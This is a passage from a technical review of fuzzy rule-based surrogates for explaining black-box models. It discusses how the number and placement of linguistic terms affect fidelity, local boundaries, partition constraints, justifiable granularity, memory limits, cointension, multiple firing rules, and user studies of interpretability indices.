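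Joining terms can replace several rules with one, but it makes the search for good rules harder. Three terms can form seven conditions on a feature: three single terms, three pairs, and all three together, which leaves the feature unrestricted. Seven such features give 7⁷ = 823,543 possible antecedents.

### Terms, features and conditions

Tekin varied the number of terms on five datasets, with random forests as the black boxes.

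| Terms per feature | Possible rules with seven features | Mean fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 0.870 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 0.893 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 0.898 |
| 5 | 78,125 | 0.910 |

Tekin prefers three terms and says the gain in fidelity levels off after that. The figures don't really show this, because the fifth term adds more than twice as much fidelity as the fourth. The half-point gain from the fourth may be noise, since fidelity on a single dataset typically varied by about 0.8 points between random seeds.

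In *Insights into Interpretability of Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, Pota and Esposito mention a rule from their earlier work of adding a term only if it cuts the error by more than 10%. If the error is the share of cases on which the surrogate and black box disagree, this rule also gives three terms on Tekin's figures, because the third term cuts disagreement by 18% and the fourth by only 5%. Going from three terms to five would cut it by 16%, so the rule stops at three only because it applies to one term at a time.

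Pota and Esposito now propose choosing the number of terms M that maximises an index. Apart from a constant factor, it is

(1 − E) / (1 + q(M − 1))

Here E is the error, and q, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much complexity counts. On Tekin's figures, five terms score best if q is below about 0.01, three if it is between 0.01 and 0.027, and two if it is higher. The index makes the trade-off explicit, but the designer still has to choose q, and a small difference in q can change which number of terms scores best.

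Using fewer features may reduce the number of rules with less loss of fidelity than using fewer terms. In Tekin's tests, mean fidelity was 0.872 with three features, 0.894 with five and 0.895 with seven. With three terms per feature, going from five features to seven multiplies the number of cells in the grid by nine, but fidelity rose by only 0.001. Five features with five terms each would have 3,125 cells, compared with 2,187 for seven features with three terms each. Tekin doesn't report a test of five features with five terms, but on these figures it looks like the better use of a similar number of rules.

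Shortening the rules also barely changes fidelity. Tekin prunes every rule that has more than three conditions, removing one condition at a time as long as the rule keeps its class and its confidence drops by no more than 0.005, and then merges rules that have become identical. Across the benchmark's 13 datasets, this cut the mean number of conditions per rule from 5.49 to 3.61 and the mean number of rules from 329.8 to 175.8. Fidelity changed by less than 0.003, so most of the removed conditions involved features that hardly mattered to the rule.

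Where the terms are placed matters about as much as having a third term. Tekin's method, which places terms according to where the black box's predictions change, reached a mean fidelity of 0.893. Placing the peaks by clustering each feature's values reached 0.886, and having each term cover about the same number of cases reached 0.868. The method's advantage over the strongest alternative is therefore 0.7 points. Tekin reports it as 2.5 points, which is the advantage over terms that cover equal numbers of cases. On one dataset, Magic Gamma, clustering did better than Tekin's method, with 0.856 against 0.829.

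One reason the gain isn't larger may be that the method centres the peaks between the model's boundaries instead of making neighbouring terms cross at them. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 100 and the model's predictions change at 20 and 30. The peaks are then at 10, 25 and 65, so "medium" remains the best word for a value until 45, even though the predictions change at 30.

### A boundary inside one word

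Local explanations have a further problem, because terms spread across a feature's whole range can hide a nearby change in the model's decision. Suppose income runs from 0 to 100, with "low" peaking at 0, "medium" at 50 and "high" at 100, and the bank's model refuses applicants near the explained case if their income is below 50. Incomes of 48 and 52 are both "medium" to degree 1 − 2/50 = 0.96. The model refuses the first applicant and approves the second, but "medium" is the best-fitting term for both.

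This is a minor flaw in a global surrogate, which covers many applicants with incomes far from 50. But in a neighbourhood that runs from 45 to 55, every income has a membership of at least 0.9 in "medium", so the condition "income is medium" does little to distinguish one applicant from another.

The surrogate's fidelity may not reveal the problem. Suppose its rules give an approval score of 0 for low incomes, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and it approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. Its score is 0.48 at an income of 48 and 0.52 at 52, so it agrees with the bank's model on every applicant. But the rule that applies almost fully at both incomes is "IF income is medium THEN the approval score is 0.5", which doesn't explain either decision. The surrogate rejects the applicant at 48 because of a membership of 0.04 in "low" and approves the one at 52 because of a membership of 0.04 in "high",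 and a reader who sees only the words doesn't know about these memberships.

Incomes of 48 and 52 would fit different words perfectly only if the evenly spaced peaks were 4 apart, which takes 26 terms. Ordinary language doesn't have 26 clearly ordered words for income, and seven features with 26 terms each would give about 8 billion possible rules.

More terms don't always help. Two terms with peaks at 0 and 100 cross at 50, so the rules "IF income is low THEN refuse" and "IF income is high THEN approve" correctly put the boundary at 50 if the stronger rule decides. If "medium" is added between them, the rules no longer put the boundary there. But even with two terms, an income of 48 is low to degree 0.52 and high to degree 0.48, so the applicant would have little reason to think "low" was the right word.

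Uneven spacing requires fewer terms. Four terms with peaks at 0, 48, 52 and 100 separate the two applicants. If the terms have flat tops, two are enough, because "low" can fit perfectly up to 48 and not at all from 52. However, these terms suit only one boundary. If the model's boundary is higher for applicants with high debts, it may be at 62 for the next applicant.

Defining the words separately for each neighbourhood can make the rules faithful again, but the same word then means different things in different explanations. If "low" peaks at 45 and "high" at 55, an income of 48 is low to degree 0.7 and an income of 52 is high to degree 0.7, which fits the boundary between them. But an income that the bank's staff would call medium is now "low", and for a richer applicant with a boundary at 80, an income of 75 could be "low" too. The engineer comparing two explanations of the gas turbine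 would have had the same difficulty.

The rules can also be circular. If the surrogate defines "low" as the income range in which the model refuses applicants, then "IF income is low THEN refuse" is true almost by definition. The applicant learns that a higher income would help, but not how much higher it would have to be.

### What the usual constraints allow

Designers of fuzzy systems have a list of constraints meant to keep terms meaningful. Pota and Esposito include coverage (every value fits some term), proper order, distinguishability (terms don't overlap too much) and a small number of terms. Each term should also fit at least one value perfectly, and its membership degrees should not fall and then rise again as the value increases.

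Bodenhofer and Bauer derive several of these constraints from the meanings of the words. Even someone who doesn't know which numbers count as "small" expects "small" to come before "medium", and expects nothing to be both "small" and "at least medium". Bodenhofer and Bauer calculate "and" as max(x + y − 1, 0), where x and y are a value's degrees of membership in the two terms. For "small and medium" to be empty under this formula, the two degrees can't add up to more than 1. Every value should also fit "at most medium or large", so the degrees of the three terms can't add up to less than 1. Together, these conditions produce a strong fuzzy partition.

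The derivation depends on that formula for "and". With the minimum, a value halfway between two peaks is still "small and medium" to degree 0.5, and with the product, to degree 0.25. Most fuzzy surrogates use the minimum or the product, but they normally apply it to conditions on different features, where the contradiction doesn't arise.

Constraints also reduce the number of parameters to fit. Bodenhofer and Bauer show that three separate terms with flat tops have twelve corner points, which the constraints reduce to four. They argue that this lost freedom needn't cause a serious loss of accuracy.

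Terms that come from clusters can easily violate the constraints. Clusters are often bell curves of different widths, which Pota and Esposito point out can break the order of the terms. Suppose "low" income is centred on 40 with a spread of 15, and "high" income on 50 with a spread of 5. An income of 65 is low to degree 0.25 but high only to degree 0.01, because the narrower curve is almost zero there.

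Linguistic terms can also be properly ordered only if the feature's values have an order. Chest pain type is a category, so in Tekin's rule containing "High chest pain type", "high" refers only to the numbers that stand for the types. A doctor would have to look up the coding to understand the rule, although Tekin says a medical expert could interpret it immediately.

These constraints still allow the words to be redefined locally. A partition with peaks at 45, 50 and 55 satisfies all of them, as does one with peaks at 0, 50 and 100, because the constraints concern only how the terms relate to one another. The only way to find out whether "low" means roughly what a loan officer means by it is to ask loan officers.

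### Ways to state the boundary

Asking experts to define the terms is the most direct way to keep them meaningful. If the bank's staff define them once, every explanation uses the same vocabulary, which readers can learn. But the model's boundaries can fall in the middle of a term. Anyone explaining the model honestly then has to admit that the bank's vocabulary can't express the difference between 48 and 52.

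A compromise is to define terms at several levels of granularity and use the coarsest level that works. The bank could divide "medium" into narrower terms such as "slightly below medium" and use them in explanations only where needed. Pedrycz (2015) argues in *Concepts and Design Aspects of Granular Models of Type-1 and Type-2* that no level of granularity is right for every problem and user.

How well it works depends on how the levels are built. If each level halves the distance between peaks, starting from three terms at 0, 50 and 100, then every level has a peak at 50, which is the model's boundary. With 17 terms, the peaks are 6.25 apart, and incomes of 48 and 52 both still fit the middle term best, to degree 0.68. They first get different terms at the next level, which has 33. An explanation would need only two or three of those 33 terms, so it could stay short, but readers would have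 to know how "slightly below medium" differs from "very slightly below medium".

Linguistic approximation keeps the exact boundary during fitting and replaces it with a term only at the end. Suppose the surrogate learns "income < 50" and the software picks the term by overlap, as Stepin and colleagues did for beer. "Low" is the best word for incomes from 0 to 25, and "medium" for those from 25 to 75. The overlap is the length two ranges share divided by the total length they cover, so the range from 0 to 50 scores 25/50, or 0.5, with "low" and 25/75, or 0.33, with "medium". The software therefore picks "low", and the applicant with an income of 48 reads "IF income is low THEN refuse", although 48 is low only to degree 0.04.

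The phrases that Bodenhofer and Bauer add to the vocabulary, such as "at most medium", can make a rule broader, but they don't help locate a boundary within a term. An income of 48 is "at most medium" to degree 1 and an income of 52 to degree 0.96, so the phrase barely separates them.

The simplest remedy is to print the number next to the word, as in "IF income is low (below 50) THEN refuse", which tells the applicant what to aim for. However, the number then gives most of the information, and the rule is hardly different from the threshold rules that fuzzy explanations were supposed to improve on. The word still adds a judgement about the number, which may help a reader who doesn't know whether 50 is a lot. But it may also mislead if "low" is only the lower of two terms available for income.

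A term can also include a number. Pota and Esposito distinguish terms for magnitude, such as "high temperature", from terms for a value, such as "around 37 °C". A term like "just under 50" has gradual edges and keeps its meaning from one explanation to the next because it is defined by the number. The HbA1c terms in Fuzzy-LORE, such as "8to9", are similar. Such terms are arguably better suited to local explanations than words like "low", though they give up everyday vocabulary.

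### The principle of justifiable granularity

These remedies don't specify how wide a term should be. One general answer is the principle of justifiable granularity, which Pedrycz (2011) presents in *The Principle of Justifiable Granularity and an Optimization of Information Granularity Allocation*. The principle applies to information granules, which are intervals, fuzzy sets or other descriptions that stand for a group of values.

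A granule should cover many of the data and also be specific. For a fuzzy set A and N values xᵢ, Pedrycz defines coverage as the average membership degree:

cov(A) = (1/N) · Σ A(xᵢ)

For an interval, this is simply the share of the values that lie inside it. The specificity of an interval from a to b falls with its length:

sp(A) = 1 − |b − a| / range

Here the range is the distance between the smallest and largest values in the data. An interval that spans the whole range has coverage 1 and specificity 0, while a single point has specificity 1 but covers almost nothing.

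*Synergistic Mechanism of Designing Information Granules* (2023) describes the usual way to balance coverage and specificity, which is to maximise their product. The procedure starts from a central value m, such as the median, and sets each bound separately. For the upper bound b, coverage is the number of values between m and b, and specificity is 1 − (b − m)/(x_max − m), where x_max is the largest value.

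Suppose we use this to define "low income" from the neighbours that the bank's model refuses, and their incomes are spread evenly from 30 to 50, with a median of 40. As the upper bound b rises from 40 to 50, coverage rises in proportion to b − 40 while specificity falls linearly from 1 to 0, so their product is highest at 45. By symmetry, the lower bound is 35, so "low" covers incomes from 35 to 45. The applicant with an income of 48 is outside this range, even though the model refused that applicant because of income.

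The principle finds a compact description of typical cases, but a local explanation needs to describe where the decision changes, which is at the edge of the refused cases. Specificity moves the bound away from that edge. Counting only refused cases towards coverage and subtracting approved ones wouldn't help here, because there are no approved cases below 50.

For distance-weighted neighbourhoods, one version caps each case's contribution to coverage at its weight, which makes the terms narrower. Suppose the neighbours are spread evenly around the applicant and the weights follow LIME's formula, with σ equal to a quarter of the distance to the furthest neighbour. If m is the applicant's own value, the best bound for an interval moves from 50% of that distance to about 28%. The width of the term then depends on σ, which someone also has to choose.

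The result also depends on the formula for specificity. Pedrycz mentions exp(−length) as an alternative. With that formula and evenly spread values, the product is highest when the interval extends one unit on each side of m, whether the unit is a euro or a thousand euros. Dividing the length by the range avoids this, but a single extreme value can then stretch the term. The principle makes the choice of width systematic and repeatable, but the choice still requires judgement.

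### Seven, plus or minus two

Writers on fuzzy systems often justify a limit on terms or conditions by citing Miller's 1956 psychology paper, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Tekin cites it for using at most seven features, for preferring three terms to five, and for judging the length of rules. These are three different quantities, and Miller didn't measure any of them.

Part of the paper concerns absolute judgement. In a typical experiment, people heard one tone at a time and had to say which of several tones it was. People could reliably tell apart about six pitches, five levels of loudness, four concentrations of salt, and between 10 and 15 positions of a mark on a line. The average over all the experiments was about 6.5 categories.

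This is the closest the paper comes to a limit on terms per feature, but the task is different. A reader of "income is medium" doesn't have to judge the income by perception, because the software has already classified it. If the figures did apply, they would allow five terms as well as three. Tekin's objection that five terms exceed the limit "per rule" doesn't hold, because a rule about seven features has at most seven conditions, however many terms each feature has.

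Miller also found that people judge each attribute less accurately when they have to judge several together. With six attributes of a tone, they could identify about 150 categories, or about 2.3 levels per attribute, since 2.3⁶ is roughly 150. By this standard, a grid of seven features with three terms each, which has 2,187 combinations, would be far too fine. People who cite the paper for a limit of seven features rarely mention this result.

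The other part concerns immediate memory. People could repeat about seven decimal digits, nine binary digits or five random one-syllable words. Miller argued that the number of chunks, or familiar units, limits immediate memory, whereas the amount of information limits absolute judgement. Miller called it "a fundamental mistake" to treat the two limits as a single process.

Memory span seems more relevant to the number of conditions in a rule, but according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, researchers have lowered their estimate of it from 7 ± 2 chunks to 4 ± 1. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, put the limit at three or four items or well-learned chunks, and at about three if people can't rehearse the words silently.

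The lower figure is not settled. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, cite estimates from five to nearly seven, and suggest that part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. In their experiments, one task gave an estimate about one unit lower than another, and they conclude that its procedure took up a unit. If so, a reader who has to remember how fuzzy rules combine may have less room for the conditions.

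Tekin's pruned rules average 3.61 conditions, which fits either estimate, but the unpruned rules average 5.49, which fits only the older one. Tekin also reports that the comparison tree needs 8.6 chunks per rule, but this counts each threshold as two chunks and each word as one. If thresholds also counted as one, the tree would need 4.3. The double count accounts for most of the difference between the tree and the pruned rules, and Tekin acknowledges that it isn't based on a direct study.

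Memory span may not matter much for a written rule. An applicant can read "age is young AND debt is high AND income is low" one condition at a time and look back. A loan officer may also recognise "young, with high debts" as a familiar type of applicant and remember it as one chunk. Memory span matters more if people have to apply the rules later without seeing them.

Understanding how conditions work together is a different task, and *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) tested something closer to it. Participants interpreted graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on others, so they had to consider the variables together. They became slower and less accurate when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance. A rule base in which the effect of debt depends on age, income and job involves four such variables.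 It may be hard to understand as a whole even if each feature has only three terms and the reader can easily check every rule.

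## What makes a set of fuzzy rules easy to understand?

Many researchers regard fuzzy rules as interpretable by nature. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely cited survey, argues that fuzzy systems make models more understandable because they operate in linguistic terms, but warns that a rule with many conditions can become hard to interpret. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls fuzzy sets and fuzzy rules self-explanatory and says that only the calculation of the output needs interpreting.

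Alonso, Castiello and Mencar give more practical reasons in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*. Experts can compare the rules with what they already know, notice inconsistencies, and edit a rule or a membership function by hand. Not all of these benefits apply to surrogates. If a loan officer edits a surrogate's rule, the bank's model still makes the same decisions. If a rule conflicts with what the officer knows, the error may be in the bank's model or only in the surrogate.

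The case that fuzzy rules are easy to understand is most convincing for small rule bases that an expert writes by hand. Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, gives an example from the textile industry. An expert used eight rules to describe how the colour yield of dyed polyester depends on temperature, time and dye concentration. A table arranges the rules by their conditions.

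| Temperature | Short time, low concentration | Long time, low concentration | Short time, high concentration | Long time, high concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | very low | very low | low | no rule |
| Medium | no rule | no rule | high (one rule), medium (another) | high |
| High | medium | medium | very high | very high |

A dyer could easily check any one of these eight rules, but two problems with the set are hard to spot by reading the list. At medium temperature, short time and high concentration, two rules apply fully and give different yields, because one of them has no condition on time. Three combinations have no rule of their own, so the output there depends on how far the neighbouring terms overlap.

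Hüllermeier accepts that people can understand models of this kind, since they are small and close to what the expert had in mind, but considers rules learned from data no more interpretable than other models and often less so. An accurate model usually needs many rules, and they interact. The learning algorithm adjusts the fuzzy sets to improve predictions, and a few outliers can shift them, so there may be no word that fits a set and means the same to different readers. Designers also have to choose between showing the membership functions, which may overload readers with technical detail, and showing words alone, which works only if the words fit.

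The objection applies to local surrogates too. They may need fewer rules than a global model, which partly addresses the concern about size, but their fuzzy sets can still be hard to name.

Alonso and colleagues write that before 1990, researchers mostly built fuzzy models from expert knowledge and took their interpretability for granted. In the 1990s, learning algorithms produced accurate models with extremely complicated rules, and some researchers began to argue that fuzzy models aren't interpretable in themselves. Alonso and colleagues agree that using fuzzy sets isn't enough, but believe that careful design can keep a learned model interpretable. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the constraints designers impose on learned rules keep the model interpretable.

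### Counting rules and checking meanings

Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, divide the criteria for interpretability into two kinds, complexity and semantics. Both apply to the rules as well as to the terms. *A new algorithm for identity verification* (2016), which concerns handwritten signatures, lists typical criteria for each of the four combinations:

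| | Rules | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Number of rules and conditions | Number of features and membership functions |
| Semantics | Rules that fire at the same time | Coverage, distinguishability and similar constraints on partitions |

Complexity is probably a popular measure because it is easy to count. But the number of rules in the whole rule base can differ greatly from the number that matter for one applicant.

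Suppose a rule base has one rule for every combination of terms, and the terms are triangles that form a strong partition. A value between two peaks belongs to two terms, so an applicant with n such values fires 2ⁿ rules. If there are seven features and all the applicant's values lie between peaks, the decision comes from 128 rules, whether each feature has three terms (2,187 rules in total) or five (78,125).

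*An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* therefore uses Average Fired Rules, the average number of rules that fire for a case. An ordinary decision tree scores 1, because each case reaches exactly one leaf. Tekin's fuzzy surrogates would score about 27. For someone who wants to understand a single decision, this index seems more relevant than the size of the rule base, although a rule that fires to degree 0.01 should count for less than one that fires to degree 0.9.

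The same study compares Average Fired Rules with the Logical View Index, which estimates how well a rule base satisfies logical properties. Minimising the first index also minimised the second. The two indices may well measure something in common, but their agreement doesn't show that either predicts how well people understand the rules.

### Cointension

None of these counts measures whether the words mean the same to the reader as in the model. Alonso and colleagues call this match in meaning cointension and consider it the essence of interpretability. For example, "young" denotes a fuzzy set in the surrogate and a concept in the reader's mind, and the two are cointensive if they refer to similar groups of people.

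In the first example, "young" peaked at age 25. If someone moves the peaks of all the age terms up by 20 years, "young" peaks at 45. The number and length of the rules stay the same, and the terms still form a strong fuzzy partition. The surrogate might become more faithful if the black box's behaviour changes around those ages. But a 45-year-old who reads "IF age is young THEN refuse" would assume that the rule didn't apply to them.

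Cointension also depends on the reader. An expert's definition of "high HbA1c" may match what other doctors mean by it but mean nothing to the patient. Designers can ask users what they mean by a term. *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems* (Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2019) mentions a study in which Balazs and Kóczy interviewed users about what they meant by "hot" in order to define the fuzzy sets. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) describes an approach that requires a shared vocabulary. The designer sets the conditions in advance, and a rule base must meet them to count as interpretable. This prevents the designer from trading a little meaning for a little accuracy, but it can leave the surrogate unable to express where the black box's decision changes.

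Alonso and colleagues extend cointension from single terms to whole models, and support this with the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski's "Comprehensibility Postulate". It holds that what a computer learns from data should resemble, in meaning and structure, what a human expert might write after observing the same things. This standard is too strict for surrogates. The newsgroup classifier in the LIME paper relied on the word "Posting" to recognise atheists, which no expert would have done. The explanation was useful because it exposed this flaw, which a surrogate resembling an expert's account would have hidden. A surrogate should use the expert's vocabulary, but its conclusions have to come from the black box.

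Readers also expect "IF" and "THEN" to mean what they do in ordinary speech. If a loan officer says "If your debts are high, we refuse", the applicant will assume that high debts are enough for a refusal. In a fuzzy rule base, the same rule may be only one of several that contribute to the result. A reader who knows exactly how the model defines "high" can therefore still misunderstand the rule.

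### When several rules fire

A common way to explain a fuzzy system's output is to quote one rule. *Counterfactual rule generation for fuzzy rule-based classification systems* gives the example of a flower that is an Iris setosa because the length and width of its sepals and petals are all low. Mendel and Bonissone (2021), in *Critical Thinking About Explainable AI (XAI) for Rule-Based Fuzzy Systems*, criticise such explanations. Several rules fire at once and the output comes from their combination, so a single rule may misstate how the output arose. *On the interpretability of fuzzy knowledge base systems* cites Mendel and Bonissone for the view that fuzzy rule systems are "not inherently interpretable".

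Suppose three rules fire for a loan applicant:

| Rule | Firing strength |
|---|---|
| IF debt is high THEN refuse | 0.5 |
| IF income is high THEN approve | 0.4 |
| IF time in job is long THEN approve | 0.3 |

If the strengths of the rules on each side are added, approval wins by 0.7 to 0.5. The strongest single rule is the one about debt, so quoting it would give an approved applicant a reason for refusal. A more sensible program would quote the strongest rule on the winning side, which is the one about income. That rule supports the right outcome, but alone it would lose to the debt rule by 0.4 to 0.5, so the approval also depended on the applicant's time in the job. Someone who read only about income might change jobs before the loan was final and be surprised when the model refused the new application.

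The problem is worse when the output is a number. Suppose the three rules recommend credit limits of €5,000, €20,000 and €30,000. The weighted average is

(0.5 × 5,000 + 0.4 × 20,000 + 0.3 × 30,000) / (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3) = €16,250

None of the rules outputs €16,250, so no single rule can explain it. The same is true of many local surrogates, because they approximate the black box's predicted probability and not just its predicted class.

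*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* excludes the calculation of the output from its list of self-explanatory components, but this calculation determines what the rules mean together.

### Letting one rule decide

One reply is to build the surrogate so that citing a single rule accurately explains its decision. Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, call rules "additive" if they are combined by voting and "sufficient" if the strongest one alone determines the result. With sufficient rules, the surrogate refuses the loan applicant because of the rule about debt alone. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues consider sufficient rules easier to interpret because only one rule classifies each case.

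Using only the strongest rule reduced accuracy very little in at least one large test, where Tekin's surrogates kept 99% of their fidelity. It works less well for numerical outputs. A small change in the applicant's debt could make the surrogate's credit limit jump from €5,000 to €20,000, even if the black box's own limit changes smoothly. Hüllermeier similarly argues that in classification, a fuzzy system loses much of its ability to interpolate if only the best-matching rule counts, and its fuzziness then means only that rules can fire to a degree.

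Even when one rule decides the prediction alone, that rule isn't enough to show when the prediction would change. If "high" debt starts at repayments of 10% of income and reaches degree 1 at 60%, as in the earlier example, the applicant's firing strength of 0.5 corresponds to repayments of 35%. Just below 30%, the strength falls below the 0.4 of the rule about income, which then decides the prediction, and the surrogate predicts approval. The 30% threshold depends on the applicant's income, which isn't part of the quoted rule.

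Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues make these hidden dependencies explicit by translating fuzzy rules into ordinary ones that produce identical decisions. They hope that this will help people who don't know fuzzy logic. One of their examples has two features and three rules:

- IF x₁ is low THEN class 0
- IF x₂ is high THEN class 1
- IF x₁ is high THEN class 2

The boundary between the two classes is a slanted line, although each rule mentions only one feature. The degree of "x₁ is low" falls from 1 at 1.12 to 0 at 4.96, and the degree of "x₂ is high" rises from 0 at 1.19 to 1 at 3.88. When x₁ is 3.04, the rule for class 0 fires to degree 0.5, and the rules predict class 0 as long as x₂ is below about 2.54. When x₁ is 2, it fires to degree 0.77, and the rules predict class 0 as long as x₂ is below about 3.26.

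To translate the rules, the method divides the cases into regions according to which rules fire. Here, only one rule fires in each of two regions, and two rules compete in each of the other two, which makes six ordinary rules. For N fuzzy rules, the number of ordinary rules can't exceed N · 2^(N−1), or 12 for three rules and 5,120 for ten, though Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues expect it to be much lower in practice. They propose using this number to measure complexity, so that classifiers with different terms can be compared fairly.

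The translation is less promising as an explanation for laypeople. Four of the six rules contain a condition such as "x₁ is low to at least the degree that x₂ is high". The rules describe the classifier exactly, but a reader has to understand membership degrees to follow them.

### Showing several rules

The other reply is to show every rule that was needed for the result, as the "robust" explanations for fuzzy trees aim to do. For the applicant whom the voting surrogate approves, those are the rules about income and time in the job. The explanation might also mention that the rule about debt counted against approval, since the applicant may want to know how close the decision was.

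An explanation can easily show three rules with one condition each, but when 27 rules fire, as in Tekin's benchmark, it has to leave most of them out, and someone has to choose which. A reasonable test of that choice is whether the displayed rules would still produce the same decision if all the omitted rules counted against it. If not, the explanation should at least give the total support for and against the decision.

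*Fingrams* (Pancho, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) presents a rule base as a network called a fingram, short for fuzzy inference-gram. Each node is a rule, and the weighted links represent interactions between rules. Pancho and colleagues distinguish the readability of a rule base, which depends on its complexity, from its comprehensibility, which also depends on the meaning of the terms and the method of reasoning. Fingrams are meant to help experts analyse comprehensibility. A fingram could show a model's designer a cluster of overlapping rules, but a loan applicant would first have to learn how to read it.

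### Fuzzy models and interpretable machine learning

In *A narrative review on the interpretability of fuzzy rule-based models*, Pickering, Cohen and De Baets (2025) examine fuzzy models from the perspective of modern interpretable machine learning. They call a model explainable if it can make itself understandable in the way a human explanation would, and interpretable if a person can tell its meaning "in the light of individual belief, judgment, or circumstance". *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* (2025) adopts these definitions. Under the second definition, whether a set of rules is interpretable depends on the reader, since a rule that is clear to a ship inspector may be obscure to a ship's owner.

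The shipbreaking study applies these ideas to a real task. A Dutch government inspectorate wants to predict which ships their owners will soon scrap, so that inspectors can warn the owners about the recycling rules. The inspectors must be able to tell a company why they contacted it. With 15 input features and three terms for each, a single rule base would need 3¹⁵ (about 14.3 million) rules, so the researchers use a hierarchical fuzzy system, which splits the task among small rule bases and passes the results from one to the next. They also restrict the terms to strong fuzzy partitions.

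According to the study, users can understand the model's decisions one at a time, but the rules are "not instructive" for the model as a whole. To find out which features matter most, the researchers use SHAP, a tool that people usually apply to black boxes. This undermines the idea that a model made of readable rules needs no further explanation, though the rules are still of some use because they give different information from a ranking of features.

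A hierarchy can also be confusing. The study cites the fuzzy systems researcher Luis Magdalena's view that hierarchies improve interpretability only if the intermediate results mean something. "Engine condition" could be a meaningful intermediate result for an inspector, while a mixture of length, age and type of propulsion probably wouldn't be.

### Do interpretability scores match people's judgements?

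Researchers often use an index to support claims about interpretability. *An Exploratory Study of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems Approach in Recommendation System* (2020) compares two versions of a career recommendation system. The version with one flat rule base scores 0.0642 on an interpretability index, and the hierarchical version scores 0.4932. The study takes the higher score as a sign that the hierarchical version is more interpretable.

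The hierarchical version consists of four rule bases. Each scores 0.4932, and so does the whole system. This would happen if the index averages the scores of the rule bases. In that case, a system with 40 such rule bases would also score 0.4932, although a reader would have ten times as many to follow. The index would then measure how simple each rule base is, but not the effort of putting them together.

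In *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009) used a web poll to evaluate the most widely used indices. The answers were so diverse that they seemed "completely different at first glance", though a careful comparison revealed some groups of users with similar views. The researchers conclude that a single numerical index isn't enough to gain wide acceptance, and that an index should adapt to the problem and to the user's own criteria. Razak and colleagues add that participants felt much more confident ranking systems than giving them numerical scores.

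A fixed index of interpretability could fail when groups of readers have different views. Suppose one surrogate has 10 rules with four conditions each and another has 20 rules with two conditions each, so both contain 40 conditions. A regulator who has to read every rule may prefer the shorter list, while an applicant who will see only one rule may prefer shorter rules. Any index that ranks one surrogate above the other would then be wrong for one of these readers.

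*Combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index* builds on the poll by arranging the aspects of interpretability in a hierarchy and including the user's preferences in the index. Such an index could predict more accurately which rule base a particular user would choose, but the user might not understand that rule base better, because people can prefer a short explanation that misleads them.

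Razak and colleagues asked 25 people at a 2017 conference on fuzzy systems in Naples to rank three systems by interpretability. The systems classified iris flowers from four measurements, and each participant received cards showing their structure, membership functions and rules. One system had a single flat rule base. Each of the other two was a hierarchy of three small rule bases. In the parallel hierarchy, two rule bases each handled two measurements and a third combined their results. In the serial hierarchy, the first rule base handled two measurements, and each of the next two added one more. Participants ranked the systems once with two terms per measurement and once with three.

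| System | Terms per feature | Rules | Ranked most interpretable | Ranked least interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2 | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| Parallel | 2 | 12 | 19 | 2 |
| Serial | 2 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Flat | 3 | 81 | 5 | 15 |
| Parallel | 3 | 27 | 18 | 3 |
| Serial | 3 | 27 | 4 | 10 |

The first places add up to slightly more than 25, presumably because some participants ranked two systems equally.

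Participants' rankings didn't depend mainly on the number of rules. The parallel and serial systems have the same number of rules, but with two terms per feature, 19 participants ranked the parallel system first and only two ranked the serial one first. With three terms, the flat system has three times as many rules as the serial one, but about the same number of participants ranked each first.

Magdalena's condition may explain the preference. If the parallel system combines petal length with petal width, its intermediate result is roughly the size of the petal. In the serial system, one intermediate result mixes three measurements and has no obvious name. Razak and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but suggest more generally that the structure of a system influences how people judge it.

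Razak and colleagues also asked participants how complex each system would be to design. Systems that seemed easier to design tended to seem more interpretable, but the correlation was statistically significant only for the flat system (r = 0.42 with two terms and 0.41 with three). Both p-values were around 0.04, and neither correlation would remain significant after a standard correction for the six tested in the study. The evidence for this link is therefore weak even for the flat system.

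Specialists ranked the systems by how interpretable they looked, without having to predict an output or find an error. Laypeople might rank them differently, and a system that looks clear may not be the one people use most accurately.

Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, tested the criteria more directly. They built a tool, FuzzIC, that calculates several complementary criteria from the literature for a given rule base, and then ran a user study of those criteria. Some criteria captured features that significantly improved interpretability in practice, while others mattered less than expected. The abstract doesn't say which were which. The mixed result is still a reason to distrust an index that sums many criteria with equal weights, because those that make little difference to readers can outweigh those that help.

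## Do people understand explanations better in words than in numbers?

A rule can state the same limit in words ("debt is high") or in numbers ("debt is above 42% of income"). The case for fuzzy explanations assumes that most people find the words easier to understand, but few studies have compared the two. The closest is *An empirical study on how humans appreciate automated counterfactual explanations* (Stepin, Alonso-Moral and colleagues, 2022), which presents counterfactuals for beers in three versions. Two use only linguistic terms, and the third adds exact values.

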